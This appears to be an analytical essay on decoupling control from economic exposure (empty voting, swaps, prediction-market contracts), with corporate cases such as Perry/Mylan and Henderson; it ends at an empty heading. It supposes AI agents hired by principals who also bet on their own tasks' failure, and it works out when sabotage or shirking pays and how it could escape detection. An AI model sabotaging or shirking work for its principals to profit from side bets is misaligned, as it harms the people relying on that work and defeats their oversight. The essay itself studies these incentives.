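# Decoupled Stakes and Incentives to Sabotage in Economies of AI Agents

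## How can someone control an outcome and gain from its failure?

Decoupling separates control over an outcome from exposure to it. For example, an investor might own 10% of a company's shares and sign a swap, a contract under which a bank takes on every rise and fall in the share price. The investor still casts 10% of the votes but loses nothing if shareholders make a bad decision and the shares lose a third of their value. If the investor also bets against the company, they keep their votes and gain money when the company does worse.

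Most institutions assume that those who control an outcome don't gain from its failure. Shareholders get votes in proportion to their shares because people who stand to lose money will probably vote with some care. Lenders get a say in how a troubled borrower reorganises because they want their money back. "Control" here means the power to change how likely an outcome is, whether by voting, refusing a deal, or doing a job well or badly. An actor's "net exposure" is the total it gains or loses, across all its holdings, when the outcome succeeds rather than fails. A hedge is a position that pays when another holding loses, so it reduces net exposure. A big enough hedge makes net exposure negative, and the actor is then better off if the outcome fails.

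In an economy of AI agents, software agents hire, pay and trade with one another on behalf of different people and firms, called their principals. An agent could do work for one principal and also hold a financial position on how that work turns out.

### What each contract pays

The simplest bet against a company is a short sale. The *Investor Bulletin* on short sales (2026) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gives an example in which an investor borrows a share and immediately sells it for $60. If the price drops to $40, the investor buys a share back, returns it to the lender and keeps $20 less costs. If the price rises to $80 instead, the investor loses $20. The possible loss is unlimited because a share price has no ceiling.

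A put option limits that loss. It gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed "strike" price up to a set date. In an example from the SEC's *An Introduction to Options* (2026), the stock trades at $72 and a put with a strike price of $70 costs $2.20 per share. If the stock falls to $60, the holder can sell a $60 share for $70, gaining $7.80 after the cost of the option. If the stock is at $75 when the option expires, the option is worthless and the holder loses only the $2.20.

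According to the law firm Proskauer's *Second Circuit Sidesteps Whether Equity Swaps Confer Beneficial Ownership* (2011), the short party in an equity swap, also called a total return swap, pays the long party based on an asset's performance, and the long party pays interest on an agreed sum in return. If the shares fall, the long party pays the short party for the loss. Another law firm, White & Case, describes the long side as a way to replicate ownership of an asset, for a fee, without owning it. The investor in the opening case is the short party and owns the shares, but the swap offsets any gain or loss on them. With 10 million shares at $50, a drop to $40 loses the investor $100 million on the shares and brings in $100 million on the swap. A rise to $60 gains $100 million on the shares and loses the same amount on the swap.

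The seller of a credit default swap (CDS) pays the buyer if a named company, government or other borrower defaults (SEC, 2012). A lender can insure a loan by buying enough of these swaps. Someone who has lent nothing can also buy them as a bet on default.

An event contract, traded on prediction markets, pays a fixed sum, often $1, if a stated event happens. Someone who buys a $1 contract for 20 cents makes 80 cents if the event happens and loses 20 cents if it doesn't. A short sale pays more the further the price falls, but an event contract or a CDS pays all at once when a single event happens, and sometimes one person can cause that event. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, seems to have had such contracts in mind in June 2026. Its proposed rule favours sports contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score, and disfavours those that depend on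 one person's actions, according to the law firm Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026).

### Adding up the exposure

One of these contracts alone isn't enough to tell what its holder wants. A put might be a bet against a company or insurance on a large shareholding. *The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) introduced the term "empty voting" for holding more votes than economic ownership, and developed an accounting method that uses the holder's whole portfolio.

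Hu and Black (2008), in *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II*, call the company where the vote takes place the host company. Votes come from its shares. Exposure comes from a sum:

*overall economic interest = host shares + coupled assets + related non-host assets*

Coupled assets are contracts, such as options, swaps, futures and stock loans, whose returns relate directly to the return on the host company's shares. They change an investor's economic exposure to the host without changing who holds the votes. Related non-host assets, such as shares in a merger partner, are assets whose value depends on what the host does. An investor's total economic interest, combining host shares with both kinds of asset, can be positive, zero or negative.

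*The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments* (Hu and Hamermesh, 2024) illustrates the first two terms with a numerical example. An investor who holds 100,000 shares and has sold 30,000 short has 100,000 votes but an economic exposure of only 70,000 shares. This investor is already an empty voter, meaning someone with substantially more votes than economic interest, but still wants the company to do well, though less strongly. If the investor has instead sold 150,000 shares short, the exposure is minus 50,000 shares, and the investor gains from votes that destroy value.

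The third term can flip the sign even without derivatives. Suppose the host company buys another firm for cash and pays $100 million more than the firm is worth. The host's shareholders lose $100 million, and the target's shareholders gain it. An investor with 2% of the host and 5% of the target loses $2 million and gains $5 million, so the overpayment leaves the investor $3 million better off. If the investor then buys more host shares and hedges them, it gains votes and has just as much incentive to favor overpaying. The hedge fund Perry built a broadly similar position around a 2004 pharmaceutical merger.

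An investor can end up in this position without planning to. Large asset managers and index funds routinely own shares in both companies in a merger, and Hu and Hamermesh argue that mainstream institutions now end up with negative interests in host companies "with surprising frequency", as a by-product of their size and diversification. This claim is about incentives and doesn't show that the funds vote accordingly.

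Share counts also don't fully determine net exposure, because options make it depend on the share price. Hu and Black give the case of an executive whose company trades at $50 and who holds a "collar", a pair of options that caps gains above $60 and losses below $45. When the options expire, the executive has full exposure between those two prices and none outside them. Such an executive might care a good deal about a small fall in the price but not at all about how far it falls below $45. To keep the analysis tractable, Hu and Hamermesh count only a merger target's shares as related non-host assets, although shares in a similar firm in the same industry could have much the same effect. Net exposure over all holdings would include those shares too, so I think it is the right quantity to ask about, but one that outsiders will rarely be able to calculate.

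### Two ways to get votes without exposure

One way is to buy shares and hedge them. Courts have long policed "vote buying", in which a shareholder sells the vote and keeps the share. Hu and Black point out that buying and hedging gets around this definition because nobody sells a vote. The investor buys shares and then sheds the price risk, and both steps are normal. The trades also need not move the share price. An investor can buy the shares from a dealer and take the short side of a swap with the same dealer, who borrows shares to cover its own risk. The votes then move from the share lender to the investor, without the investor or the dealer trading on the open market.

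The other way is to borrow the shares. Only those who own a company's stock on a particular day, the record date, can vote at the coming meeting. Someone can borrow shares just before that day and return them just after, a strategy Hu and Black call "record date capture". The borrower passes any dividends back to the lender and returns the same number of shares whatever their price, so it has the votes but no financial exposure, which stays with the lender. *Vote Trading and Information Aggregation* (Christoffersen, Geczy and colleagues, 2007) reports a median gap of 54 days between record date and meeting in its US sample, so a borrower may have returned the shares weeks before the meeting it votes at.

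Borrowing shares to vote them does seem to happen, and it has been cheap. Christoffersen and colleagues examined a year of stock loans by one large US custodian bank, from November 1998 to October 1999, around 6,764 record dates. The bank had lent out 0.22% of a company's shares on an average day and 0.275% on record dates. Borrowing on record dates had no detectable extra cost beyond the ordinary price of about $8 a day for $1 million of shares. At that rate, borrowing the votes on $100 million of stock for a day would cost roughly $800. These are old, wholesale prices, closest to what a large hedge fund would have paid, and smaller investors probably paid more.

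The data show that votes can move on a large scale without exposure moving with them, but the record-date spike is not a count of would-be saboteurs. Christoffersen and colleagues think that poorly informed shareholders were letting their votes pass to better informed ones who wanted the same things, and the near-zero price fits that explanation.

US margin rules make this harder by restricting many traders to borrowing shares for a "permitted purpose", such as a short sale, though Christoffersen and colleagues note that the rules exempt brokers with many retail customers. A borrower also has to know the record date in time. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (2022) found that in 91% of cases, firms announced the date only after it had passed. But federal rules require firms to notify brokers at least 20 trading days ahead, and the study also reports that the New York Stock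 Exchange sells nonpublic record-date information to select investors. I suspect these obstacles stop amateurs more than professionals.

Short selling also starts with borrowed shares, and it might look like a third way to become an empty voter. It isn't one, because the short seller sells the borrowed shares and the votes go with them. The buyer gets ordinary shares with ordinary votes. The short seller wants the company to fail and has no say in whether it does. The trouble comes when someone borrows more shares than they sell:

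| Position | Votes | Exposure, in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 100 shares | 100 | +100 |
| Buys 100 shares and hedges them all with a swap | 100 | 0 |
| Borrows 100 shares over the record date and keeps them | 100 | 0 |
| Lends 100 shares over the record date | 0 | +100 |
| Borrows 100 shares and sells them (a plain short sale) | 0 | −100 |
| Borrows 200 shares, sells 100 and keeps 100 | 100 | −100 |

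Hu and Black's 2008 article treats the stock loan as a coupled asset that cancels out the borrowed share, while Hu and Hamermesh leave borrowing out of the sum and analyse it separately. The borrower's incentives are the same under both approaches.

### From votes to other kinds of control

This accounting also applies to forms of control other than voting. Hu and Black extend it to lenders, who can insure a loan with a CDS and still keep the power to refuse a rescue deal. They also mention firms that advise institutional investors on how to vote. These advisers own no shares, but about a quarter of the clients of one such firm, Institutional Shareholder Services, routinely followed its guidelines at the time. Advisers hold this power only as long as their clients let them, Hu and Black observe, and the same is true of anyone who works for someone else.

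The same sum applies to a worker, with the worker's earnings from success in place of the host shares. Suppose a contractor will receive $10,000 for finishing a project by a deadline, and nothing otherwise. A prediction market sells 10-cent contracts that pay $1 each if the project is late. The contractor buys 4,000 of them for $400, as insurance. Finishing on time then leaves the contractor with $9,600 and finishing late leaves $3,600, a net exposure of $6,000. If the contractor instead buys 15,000 contracts for $1,500, finishing on time leaves $8,500 and finishing late leaves $13,500, so the exposure is minus $5,000. The price of the contracts doesn't affect the exposure, because the contractor has paid it either way.

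A contractor can miss a deadline alone, but a shareholder with 10% of the votes can usually cause harm only if others vote the same way.

### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage means deliberately making an outcome fail or get worse. The contractor could behave badly in several other ways, which need different remedies.

The contractor might shirk, working too little because work is tiring or another client pays better. A shirker gains from the effort saved and would be glad if the project were somehow finished on time anyway. The contractor with 15,000 contracts would be $5,000 worse off if that happened.

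Or the contractor might learn that a supplier has gone bust, realise that the project will be late whatever anyone does, and buy contracts before the news gets out. Trading on this inside information takes money from whoever sold the contracts, but it doesn't make the project any later.

Manipulating the price also leaves the project unchanged. The contractor could place a burst of conspicuous orders, push the contract's price from 10 cents to 30, and sell to the people who followed. The SEC's bulletin on short sales gives similar examples of illegal conduct, such as trading to create the appearance of an active market. In 2022 the SEC charged the investment firm Archegos with manipulating stock prices through total return swaps. The alleged scheme targeted share prices and didn't require Archegos to change how the companies ran their businesses. Outcome manipulation, which includes sabotage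 to win a bet, instead changes the event that determines whether a contract pays.

These can overlap. A saboteur who buys contracts first is trading on a plan that nobody else knows about. From outside, a project delayed by sabotage can look the same as one delayed by laziness, but the size of the hedge is a clue to which it was. The contractor with 4,000 contracts has less reason to work hard than one with none, and may well shirk, but still loses $6,000 if the project is late. The position itself gives the contractor a reason to sabotage the project only when net exposure falls below zero.

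## When does a position against an outcome make sabotage pay?

Negative exposure gives an agent a reason to want failure, but whether sabotage is worthwhile depends on how much the agent can raise the chance of failure and what doing so would cost.

### The condition

Suppose an agent earns a fee B if a task succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent also holds n contracts that each pay $1 if the task fails. Under honest work the task fails with probability p. Sabotage raises that probability by d and costs the agent D, which includes both the effort involved and the expected penalty (the chance of getting caught times the loss that would follow). Leaving aside what the contracts cost, the agent can expect:

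*from honest work: (1 − p)B + pn*

*from sabotage: (1 − p − d)B + (p + d)n − D*

The second line exceeds the first by d(n − B) − D, so sabotage pays when

*d(n − B) > D*

The term n − B is the agent's net exposure with its sign reversed. If n − B is negative or zero, sabotage is not worth its cost, however much control the agent has.

Suppose the fee is $100 and sabotage raises the chance of failure from 5% to 95%, so d is 0.9. Each contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if the job fails. If sabotage is free and safe, it pays once the agent holds more than 100 contracts, which cost $5. If D is $90, then 0.9(n − 100) must exceed 90, so the threshold rises to 200 contracts, which cost $10. Such a small bet can outweigh the fee because each contract pays twenty times its price.

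A penalty that deters sabotage when an agent's position is small may not deter it when the position is large. An agent holding 1,000 contracts, bought for $50 in total, gains $810 from sabotage before costs. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty would have to be over $16,200 to deter the agent.

A large position can also make up for weak control over the outcome. An agent who can only raise the chance of failure from 5% to 7%, at the same cost of $90, needs more than 4,600 contracts to profit. At 5 cents each, 4,600 contracts would cost $230.

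### What the price changes

The price of the contracts isn't in the condition, since the agent has already paid it, but it does matter when the agent decides whether to buy. Compare buying n contracts at price c and then sabotaging the task with buying nothing and working honestly. The first plan is better when

*(p + d − c)n > dB + D*

At 5 cents, this gives the same thresholds as before, because 5 cents is exactly what a contract is worth if the agent works honestly. At higher prices the plan needs more contracts and much more money:

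| Price per contract | Threshold if D = $0 | Threshold if D = $90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 100 contracts ($5) | 200 contracts ($10) |
| 50 cents | 200 contracts ($100) | 400 contracts ($200) |
| 90 cents | 1,800 contracts ($1,620) | 3,600 contracts ($3,240) |
| 95 cents | never pays | never pays |

Sellers who were sure that every buyer was a saboteur would charge at least 95 cents, and nobody would find the plan worthwhile.

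A high price doesn't deter sabotage by someone who already holds the contracts, though. Suppose a contractor insures a $200 fee with 150 contracts at 50 cents each, and the principal later cuts the fee to $100. The contractor would never have bought the contracts in order to sabotage the task, but now that the contractor holds them, free sabotage would bring in $45 more than not sabotaging.

### Who sells to a saboteur?

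Sellers lose an average of 90 cents on every contract a saboteur buys for 5 cents, so the plan depends on finding people willing to sell. It can work even if sellers suspect sabotage. If they think one buyer in ten is a saboteur, the fair price is 14 cents, and with D at zero the plan still pays if the saboteur buys at least 112 contracts, which cost about $16. A saboteur does better when saboteurs are rare, because sellers then charge less. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reaches a similar result for contracts on the price of an asset. In its model, a manipulator buys a contract and can then trade the asset to push its price just before the contract settles. The more often other traders expect a push, the more they discount it and the less it moves the price, so the manipulator pushes only some of the time.

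Retail traders seem to bear most of the losses. Dai and colleagues studied five-minute Bitcoin contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. In the periods they classed as manipulated, 821 accounts gained $8.2 million over two months, while retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers, who post standing offers to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million. The researchers selected the 821 accounts by their profits in those periods, so some may just have been lucky. But the same accounts only broke even in other periods, which luck wouldn't obviously explain.

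Market makers can make money even when some of their customers are better informed than they are. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts. Informed traders moved prices more in contracts about a single person or company than in contracts on things like inflation or stock indices. Yet market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on the single-name contracts and 0.82 cents on the others. Other customers overpaid for "yes" by enough to cover what the market makers lost to informed traders.

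This could help a saboteur when the bet is on whether a project will succeed. If enthusiasts overpay for "yes, the project will finish on time", "no" is cheap. However, the study measures all informed trading and doesn't identify sabotage. Market makers' tolerance also has limits, since they lost money on average after the most one-sided runs of orders on single-name contracts at mid-range prices.

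Some sellers of failure contracts are hedging: they would gain from failure, so they sell the contracts to insure against success. This pays whoever buys the contracts and can cause the failure. *Your Enemies Can Use Your Prediction Markets Against You* (lsusr, 2022) gives a science-fiction example. Mars would like a coup on Ceres and values it at 5 million coins, so it buys contracts that pay 5 million if there is no coup. Space pirates can take the other side of the trade and then stage the coup. The government of Ceres could also take the other side and switch its allegiance. Similarly, a rival firm that expects to gain $50,000 if a project fails might sell 50,000 failure contracts as insurance. The project's own contractor can buy them and then make the project fail, without ever speaking to the rival. One commenter on lsusr's post objected that the pirates would need money up front for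 both the contracts and the coup. That objection matters for an invasion, but a contractor can miss a deadline at very little cost.

An automated market maker is a program that quotes a price to anyone and raises it as they buy. Under a common pricing formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule, the program's sponsor sets its maximum loss in advance. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (Li, Chaliasos and Xu, 2026) describes this loss as a subsidy to better-informed traders. A saboteur can collect most of it. Suppose the price of failure starts at 5 cents and the sponsor can lose at most $1,000. A saboteur who can make failure 95% likely does best by buying until the price reaches 95 cents. That takes about 1,970 contracts, which cost $980 and pay $1,870 on average, so the expected profit is about $885. This profit is proportional to the sponsor's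 maximum loss. In the base example, the agent gives up $90 of expected fee and bears $90 of other costs, so the plan loses money on average if the maximum loss is below about $200. A sponsor could therefore make this market safe by keeping the subsidy small, but honest forecasters would then have less reason to trade.

Insurers deal with the problem by limiting n. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) explains that the law doesn't let people insure a stranger's life or buy fire insurance that pays 200% of a house's value. A payout no larger than the loss keeps n at or below B, so d(n − B) can't be positive. By contrast, an event contract pays its holder the same amount whatever they stood to lose.

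### Thin markets and detection

A saboteur may also struggle to buy enough contracts. Someone who sells a failure contract at 5 cents has to lock up the other 95 cents until it settles, so few people offer large amounts. Li and colleagues examined 673 Polymarket markets in September 2026 in which one side traded between 0.5 and 5 cents. An order for 10,000 contracts typically cost 1.12 times the mid price (halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell) in the 159 deepest markets, and 6.6 times the mid price in the other 514.

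If the mid price is 5 cents, buying at 6.6 times that price means paying 33 cents, so the order costs $3,300. A saboteur who can make failure 95% likely still expects to collect $9,500. Thin markets limit the profit, but in this example the saboteur expects to make $6,200 before accounting for the lost fee and the risk of getting caught.

Price impact is a much better defence against agents with little control over the outcome. An agent who can only raise the chance of failure from 5% to 7% has nothing to gain once the average price reaches 7 cents. This may be part of why sabotage for profit seems so rare in stock markets. *Foul Play in Information Markets* (Hanson, 2006) describes Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber who set off a logic bomb in a thousand of its computers in 2002. He had spent $20,000 on options that would pay if its share price fell. The attack did $3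 million of damage, but Duronio had very little control over the share price, which didn't fall, and he was soon caught.

Hanson thinks secrecy is a further obstacle. Share prices move for many other reasons, so a backer would need many acts of sabotage to be fairly confident of a profit, and would risk exposure with each new accomplice. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, concludes that successful sabotage seems limited to people who trade with their own money, cause the harm themselves and feel fairly safe from detection. The contractor in the base example, who needs $10 and no accomplice, fits this description well.

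An earlier Hanson paper, *Issues in Information Market Design*, also treated market size as reassuring, because stock markets were far thicker than any imaginable new information market. Total volume has since grown enough to weaken this argument. Dai and colleagues report that Kalshi and Polymarket together traded about $24 billion in April 2026. Individual contracts are often still thin, but that doesn't always prevent large profits. Macey and Enriques cite bets that Nicolás Maduro would be out of power by the end of January 2026, which made about $485,000 on $38,500 at an average price of 7.4 cents, apparently without much effect on the price. They treat this as insider trading, not sabotage, but a saboteur would also need to buy a large position without moving the price much.

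Macey and Enriques argue that such trades are at least easy to spot, because a new account with a six-figure bet on an unlikely event stands out. A $10 bet wouldn't stand out. On a public blockchain, the record of a trade is also permanent, but it doesn't show who owns the account or why they traded. The sabotage itself may look normal too. Baseball pitchers often throw balls instead of strikes, so one bad pitch doesn't prove that the pitcher missed on purpose.

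### When several people can change the outcome

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a market in which employees bet on whether a project they are working on will meet its deadline. The employees start with different beliefs about the project and receive private information. Each one chooses how much to bet and how hard to push the project towards success or failure. A push adds to or subtracts from the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure). Bigger pushes cost disproportionately more, and a push towards failure costs the same as an equal push towards success.

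In equilibrium, everyone who holds a position pushes in the direction of their bet. Optimists help the project and pessimists sabotage it. With the kind of risk aversion that Ottaviani and Sørensen assume, each trader pushes until the cost of pushing slightly harder equals

*(the trader's estimate of the chance of success − the market price) / the trader's risk aversion*

A negative result means a push towards failure. The two sides partly cancel out, which wastes the effort of both.

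The two traders' pushes usually don't cancel out. For two equally risk-averse traders, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the net push is towards failure when the price of success is above 50 cents, and towards success when it is below. Suppose the price is 80 cents, the pessimist puts the chance of success at 50% and the optimist at 94%. The pessimist is 30 percentage points away from the price and the optimist only 14. If the marginal cost rises in proportion to the push, the pessimist pushes about twice as hard. This is because a given change in log-odds moves a probability most when it is near 50%, so the pessimist gets more for the same effort.

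This result is awkward for companies because a market on a project that is going well tends to make it go worse. But the traders in the model have no fee or reputation at stake in the project, so any net bet on failure gives them negative exposure. An employee who has $200 to gain from success and holds 50 failure contracts would still work towards success. The model therefore probably overstates sabotage by people who have a lot to lose from failure. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave it to later work to measure how much manipulation occurs.

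Their traders work against each other because they bet against each other. Two traders can both profit if they bet against an automated market maker instead. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who trade one after the other and then each take an action that determines half of the outcome. The price starts at 50 cents. Under the logarithmic rule, the first trader can move it to 80 cents and stop, which leaves the second enough profit to join in, push the price to $1 and act the same way. If the first trader went past 80 cents, the second would do better by betting and acting against the first.

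So the two can split the market maker's money without making an agreement, and the 80-cent price is weak evidence about the project. The price is informative only if the second person is unlikely to trade. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, which uses a different scoring rule, the chance that the second person doesn't trade has to be above 95%.

### Is failure easier to cause than success?

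For a lot of work, harming a project seems easier than improving it, although Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the two are equally hard. A project might have ten steps, each done by a different person, and succeed only if every step works. If each step works 99.5% of the time, the project succeeds about 95% of the time. Any one of the ten people can reduce this to zero by botching their step, but can raise it by only about half a percentage point by doing the step perfectly. Macey and Enriques mention a tennis player who makes money by throwing a singles match, which is easier than winning one because a player can't simply decide to win.

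The claim fails where there are backups. Suppose ten people independently look for a fault, each has a 26% chance of finding it, and one success is enough. The group again succeeds about 95% of the time. If one member deliberately finds nothing, the chance of success drops by less than two percentage points. When Duronio sabotaged PaineWebber's computers, backup systems prevented any loss of data. For some other events, such as whether an executive says a particular word in a speech, both outcomes are about equally easy to bring about.

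When a task will probably succeed, it is also cheaper to buy a large stake in its failure than in its success. $5 buys 100 failure contracts at 5 cents each, but only about five success contracts at 95 cents. An agent with a $100 fee can go from an exposure of $100 to −$100 by spending $10. Going from $100 to $300 would cost $190, and the agent could raise the chance of success by at most five points. When everyone expects a project to fail, success contracts are the cheap ones, and someone who knows how to rescue the project can earn a large reward by buying them and then rescuing it.

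A bet on success can also improve routine work if the fee alone is too small to justify careful work. Suppose careful work costs an agent $12 in extra effort and raises the chance of success from 80% to 95%. Care then pays only if 0.15 times the agent's net exposure is more than $12, so the exposure must be above $80. A $60 fee alone is not enough, but if the agent also holds 30 success contracts, its exposure is $90 and care pays. A bond, money that the agent forfeits on failure, has the same effect. The contracts reward only the event they name, though, so an agent that bets on meeting a deadline might finish on time by doing worse work.

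### Partial hedges

By the same arithmetic, even a small bet on failure can stop an agent from taking care. With a $100 fee and no contracts, careful work gains the agent $15 and costs $12. If the agent buys 30 failure contracts as insurance, for $1.50 in total, success leaves it only $70 better off than failure. It still wouldn't sabotage the task, even if sabotage cost nothing, but careful work now gains it only $10.50. The agent therefore stops taking care, and the chance of failure rises from 5% to 20%.

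Careful work stops paying once the agent holds just over 20 contracts, and sabotage starts to pay only above 100. Between those numbers, the agent shirks. The seller of the contracts loses money in this range too, because it charged 5 cents for a contract that now pays out a fifth of the time.

This makes it harder to decide how much hedging to allow. Hanson suggests limiting each employee's position and gives the example of someone who would gain at least $200 in professional reputation if a project finished on time. If a remaining stake of $100 is enough to stop this employee from harming the project, the company can let them hold contracts that pay $100 if it is late. That should prevent sabotage, but it also halves the employee's reason to work. Suppose an evening's work would make the project ten percentage points more likely to finish on time. The hedge reduces the value of that work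 to the employee from $20 to $10, so an employee who values a free evening at $15 would no longer do it.

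## Have hedged shareholders voted against their own company?

Hedge funds have acquired large blocks of votes in companies while protecting themselves against a fall in the share price, and some stood to gain from a result that would hurt the other shareholders. Clear cases of such votes damaging a company are much harder to find. A hedge fund's votes apparently decided the result in only one of the four best-known disputes, and the evidence about that fund's position comes from press reports.

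### Perry, Mylan and King (2004)

In July 2004 the drug maker Mylan agreed to buy King Pharmaceuticals, offering 0.9 of a Mylan share for each King share, 61% more than King's market price. The hedge fund Perry owned 4.3 million King shares, with a paper loss of $20.4 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009), an order settling a disclosure case against the fund, describes what Perry did next.

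Perry first sold Mylan shares short against its King shares, a common trade called merger arbitrage. If the merger closed, each King share would become 0.9 of a Mylan share, which Perry could use to return the shares it had borrowed. Its profit would be the difference between the prices of 0.9 of a Mylan share and one King share before the merger, and it would get that profit only if the merger closed.

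In September the investor Carl Icahn disclosed that he owned 6.8% of Mylan and opposed the deal. Within ten days the gap widened from $3.26 to $5.19 as traders came to doubt that Mylan's shareholders would approve it. To cancel out Icahn's votes, Perry bought 26.6 million Mylan shares, or 9.89% of the company, worth about $492 million. Two banks borrowed 21 million of these shares and sold them to Perry, which hedged them through swaps with the same banks. Perry's existing short sales offset the other 5.6 million.

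The block of votes cost Perry $5.76 million after interest. If the merger had closed on November 11, 2004, Perry would have made $21.3 million instead of losing $20.4 million, a difference of $41.7 million. On those figures, the votes were worth buying if they made the merger at least about 14 percentage points more likely to close.

Secrecy made the plan more profitable, because Perry was still adding to its bet on the merger and the gap would have narrowed if other traders had known about the votes. One employee asked a broker for "the most discreet way to print this", where "print" means to report a trade. Perry bought the banks' shares after hours or on foreign markets, where the trades didn't appear in the public record.

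Hu and Black (2006) wrote in *Empty Voting and Hidden (Morphable) Ownership* that Perry stood to profit more the more Mylan overpaid. The SEC's later account suggests instead that once Mylan had fixed the exchange ratio and Perry had matched its King shares with short sales, Perry's profit depended on the merger closing and not on how bad it was for Mylan. Perry therefore had a reason to vote for the merger however much it cost Mylan's other shareholders.

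Perry's trades and their purpose are well documented, but Perry never got to use the votes, so they did Mylan no harm. King announced that it would have to restate its earnings, and the companies called off the merger in February 2005, for reasons the SEC describes as unrelated to Perry's trading. Without admitting or denying the findings, Perry paid a $150,000 penalty for disclosing its stake almost two months late. The SEC's case was about disclosure, and the SEC didn't say in its order that voting hedged shares is illegal.

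### Stark, M-Flex and MFS (2006)

WBL, a Singapore company, owned majority stakes in two circuit makers, Multi-Fineline Electronix (M-Flex) in California and MFS in Singapore. In 2006, at WBL's suggestion, M-Flex offered about $500 million for MFS. Because WBL was on both sides of the deal, M-Flex's charter required approval from a majority of the shares that WBL and its affiliates didn't own, as well as from a majority of all shares. In August, after MFS reported lower sales and profits, M-Flex's board turned against the deal and recommended that the minority shareholders vote no.

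The hedge fund group Stark said it would vote yes. According to Multi-Fineline Electronix's *Form 8-K* (2006), which announced a lawsuit against Stark, the group owned 18.4% of M-Flex but about 48% of the minority's shares. The charter counted only shares represented at the meeting, so Stark could have carried the minority vote alone if minority turnout was below 96%. The rule was meant to protect small shareholders from WBL, but it left one hedge fund group close to being able to approve or block the deal by itself.

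M-Flex alleged that Stark also owned 32,075,000 undisclosed MFS shares and had hedged its M-Flex shares with short sales or other derivatives. If that was true, Stark would have gained from M-Flex overpaying for MFS.

The hedge remains an allegation. Hu and Black (2008) use the case as their opening example of negative exposure, but they take the facts from M-Flex's complaint and explicitly assume they are correct. A federal court dismissed the suit against Stark in December 2006. M-Flex also sued WBL to make it vote against the deal. Delaware Litigation's *Claim by Corporation Against Controlling Shareholder Fails* (2007) reports that the court rejected this claim because it lacked jurisdiction over WBL and the dispute wasn't ready for a ruling. That decision didn't establish what Stark held or wanted.

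WBL's shareholders voted the deal down in June 2007. M-Flex's shares rose more than 5% on the news, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *M-Flex Gets Out of Unwanted Acquisition*. With 24.6 million shares trading at around $16, that is a gain of about $20 million. The rise suggests that investors also thought the merger would have hurt M-Flex, but it can't show whether Stark had hedged. Multi-Fineline Electronix's *Form 10-K* for that year records $7.8 million of expenses from the abandoned acquisition. These expenses came from the whole deal, which WBL had proposed, so they don't measure any harm Stark did.

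### Henderson Investment (2006)

Henderson Land, a Hong Kong company, tried to buy the 25% of its affiliate Henderson Investment that it didn't already own. Under Hong Kong's rules, such a buyout fails if holders of more than 10% of the publicly held shares, in this case about 2.5% of all shares, vote against it. In January 2006, holders of 75.5 million shares, or 2.7% of the total, voted no, which was enough to block the buyout. Henderson Investment's share price fell 17% the next day.

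Hu and Black write that one or more hedge funds appear to have borrowed shares before the record date, voted them against the buyout and then sold them short, knowing the deal would fail. One fund alone voted at least 72 million shares, which may have been enough to block it. If this account is right, a shareholder with negative exposure defeated an offer the other shareholders wanted. But Hu and Black warn that some of their case descriptions rely on news reports of market rumours, and all their sources for this case are press articles.

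*Henderson Investment, Post Mortem* (2006), published within days of the vote by Webb-site, a Hong Kong site on corporate governance, took the opposite view. It called the talk about hedge funds unsubstantiated rumour and argued that Henderson Land lost because it offered too little. A long-term investor who thinks an offer is too low will also vote no, and the count doesn't show which votes were cast with borrowed shares. Webb-site thought it very unlikely that all the no votes came from borrowed shares.

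Webb-site also reports that only about 1% of the public shares, roughly 7 million, changed hands in the last two days before the meeting. This makes part of Hu and Black's account less plausible, because a fund couldn't have sold most of a 72-million-share block on the exchange in that time. To make a large profit from the fall, it would probably have needed to borrow more shares and sell them earlier, or to bet against the company in some other way. Hong Kong's disclosure rules wouldn't necessarily have revealed this, since an investor who owned less than 5% of a company didn't have to report short positions.

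The 17% fall was a real loss for shareholders who wanted to sell to Henderson Land. But the price had risen beforehand because investors expected the buyout to succeed, and the fall at least partly reversed that rise, so it isn't evidence that the business itself became worth less.

### Mason and Telus (2012)

In February 2012 the Canadian telecoms company Telus proposed to turn each of its non-voting shares into one voting share. The US hedge fund Mason bought shares and sold others short until it had almost 20% of the votes but a minimal net stake in the company, according to Mondaq's *Empty Voting a Challenge to Shareholder Democracy*.

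Mason was betting on the difference in price between the two classes. Suppose voting shares trade at $52 and non-voting shares at $50. A fund that owns one voting share and has sold one non-voting share short loses $2 if the proposed exchange makes the two classes identical. If the exchange fails and the gap widens to $4, the fund gains $2. Its gains and losses cancel out when both prices rise or fall by the same amount, so it has almost no exposure to the company as a whole but negative exposure to the proposal.

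Some unhedged shareholders had a similar reason to object, because anyone who had paid extra for voting shares would lose that premium in a one-for-one exchange. Mason's vote could therefore hurt one class of shareholders and help another, which makes "harm to the company" hard to define in this case.

Mason also demanded its own shareholder meeting. A lower court ruled the request invalid, but the British Columbia Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in October 2012. Mondaq's *BC Court of Appeal Rules Empty Voting Must Be Dealt With* reports that the judges accepted that empty voting was a concern but left it to regulators and legislators. Mason's right to vote its shares "was never in doubt", according to the law firm Davies' *Guide to Shareholder Activism and Proxy Contests in Canada*. A court nevertheless approved a new version of the one-for-one exchange over Mason's opposition, and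 the two sides agreed to stop litigating, according to Mondaq's *Court Approves Telus Arrangement*.

### How common is this?

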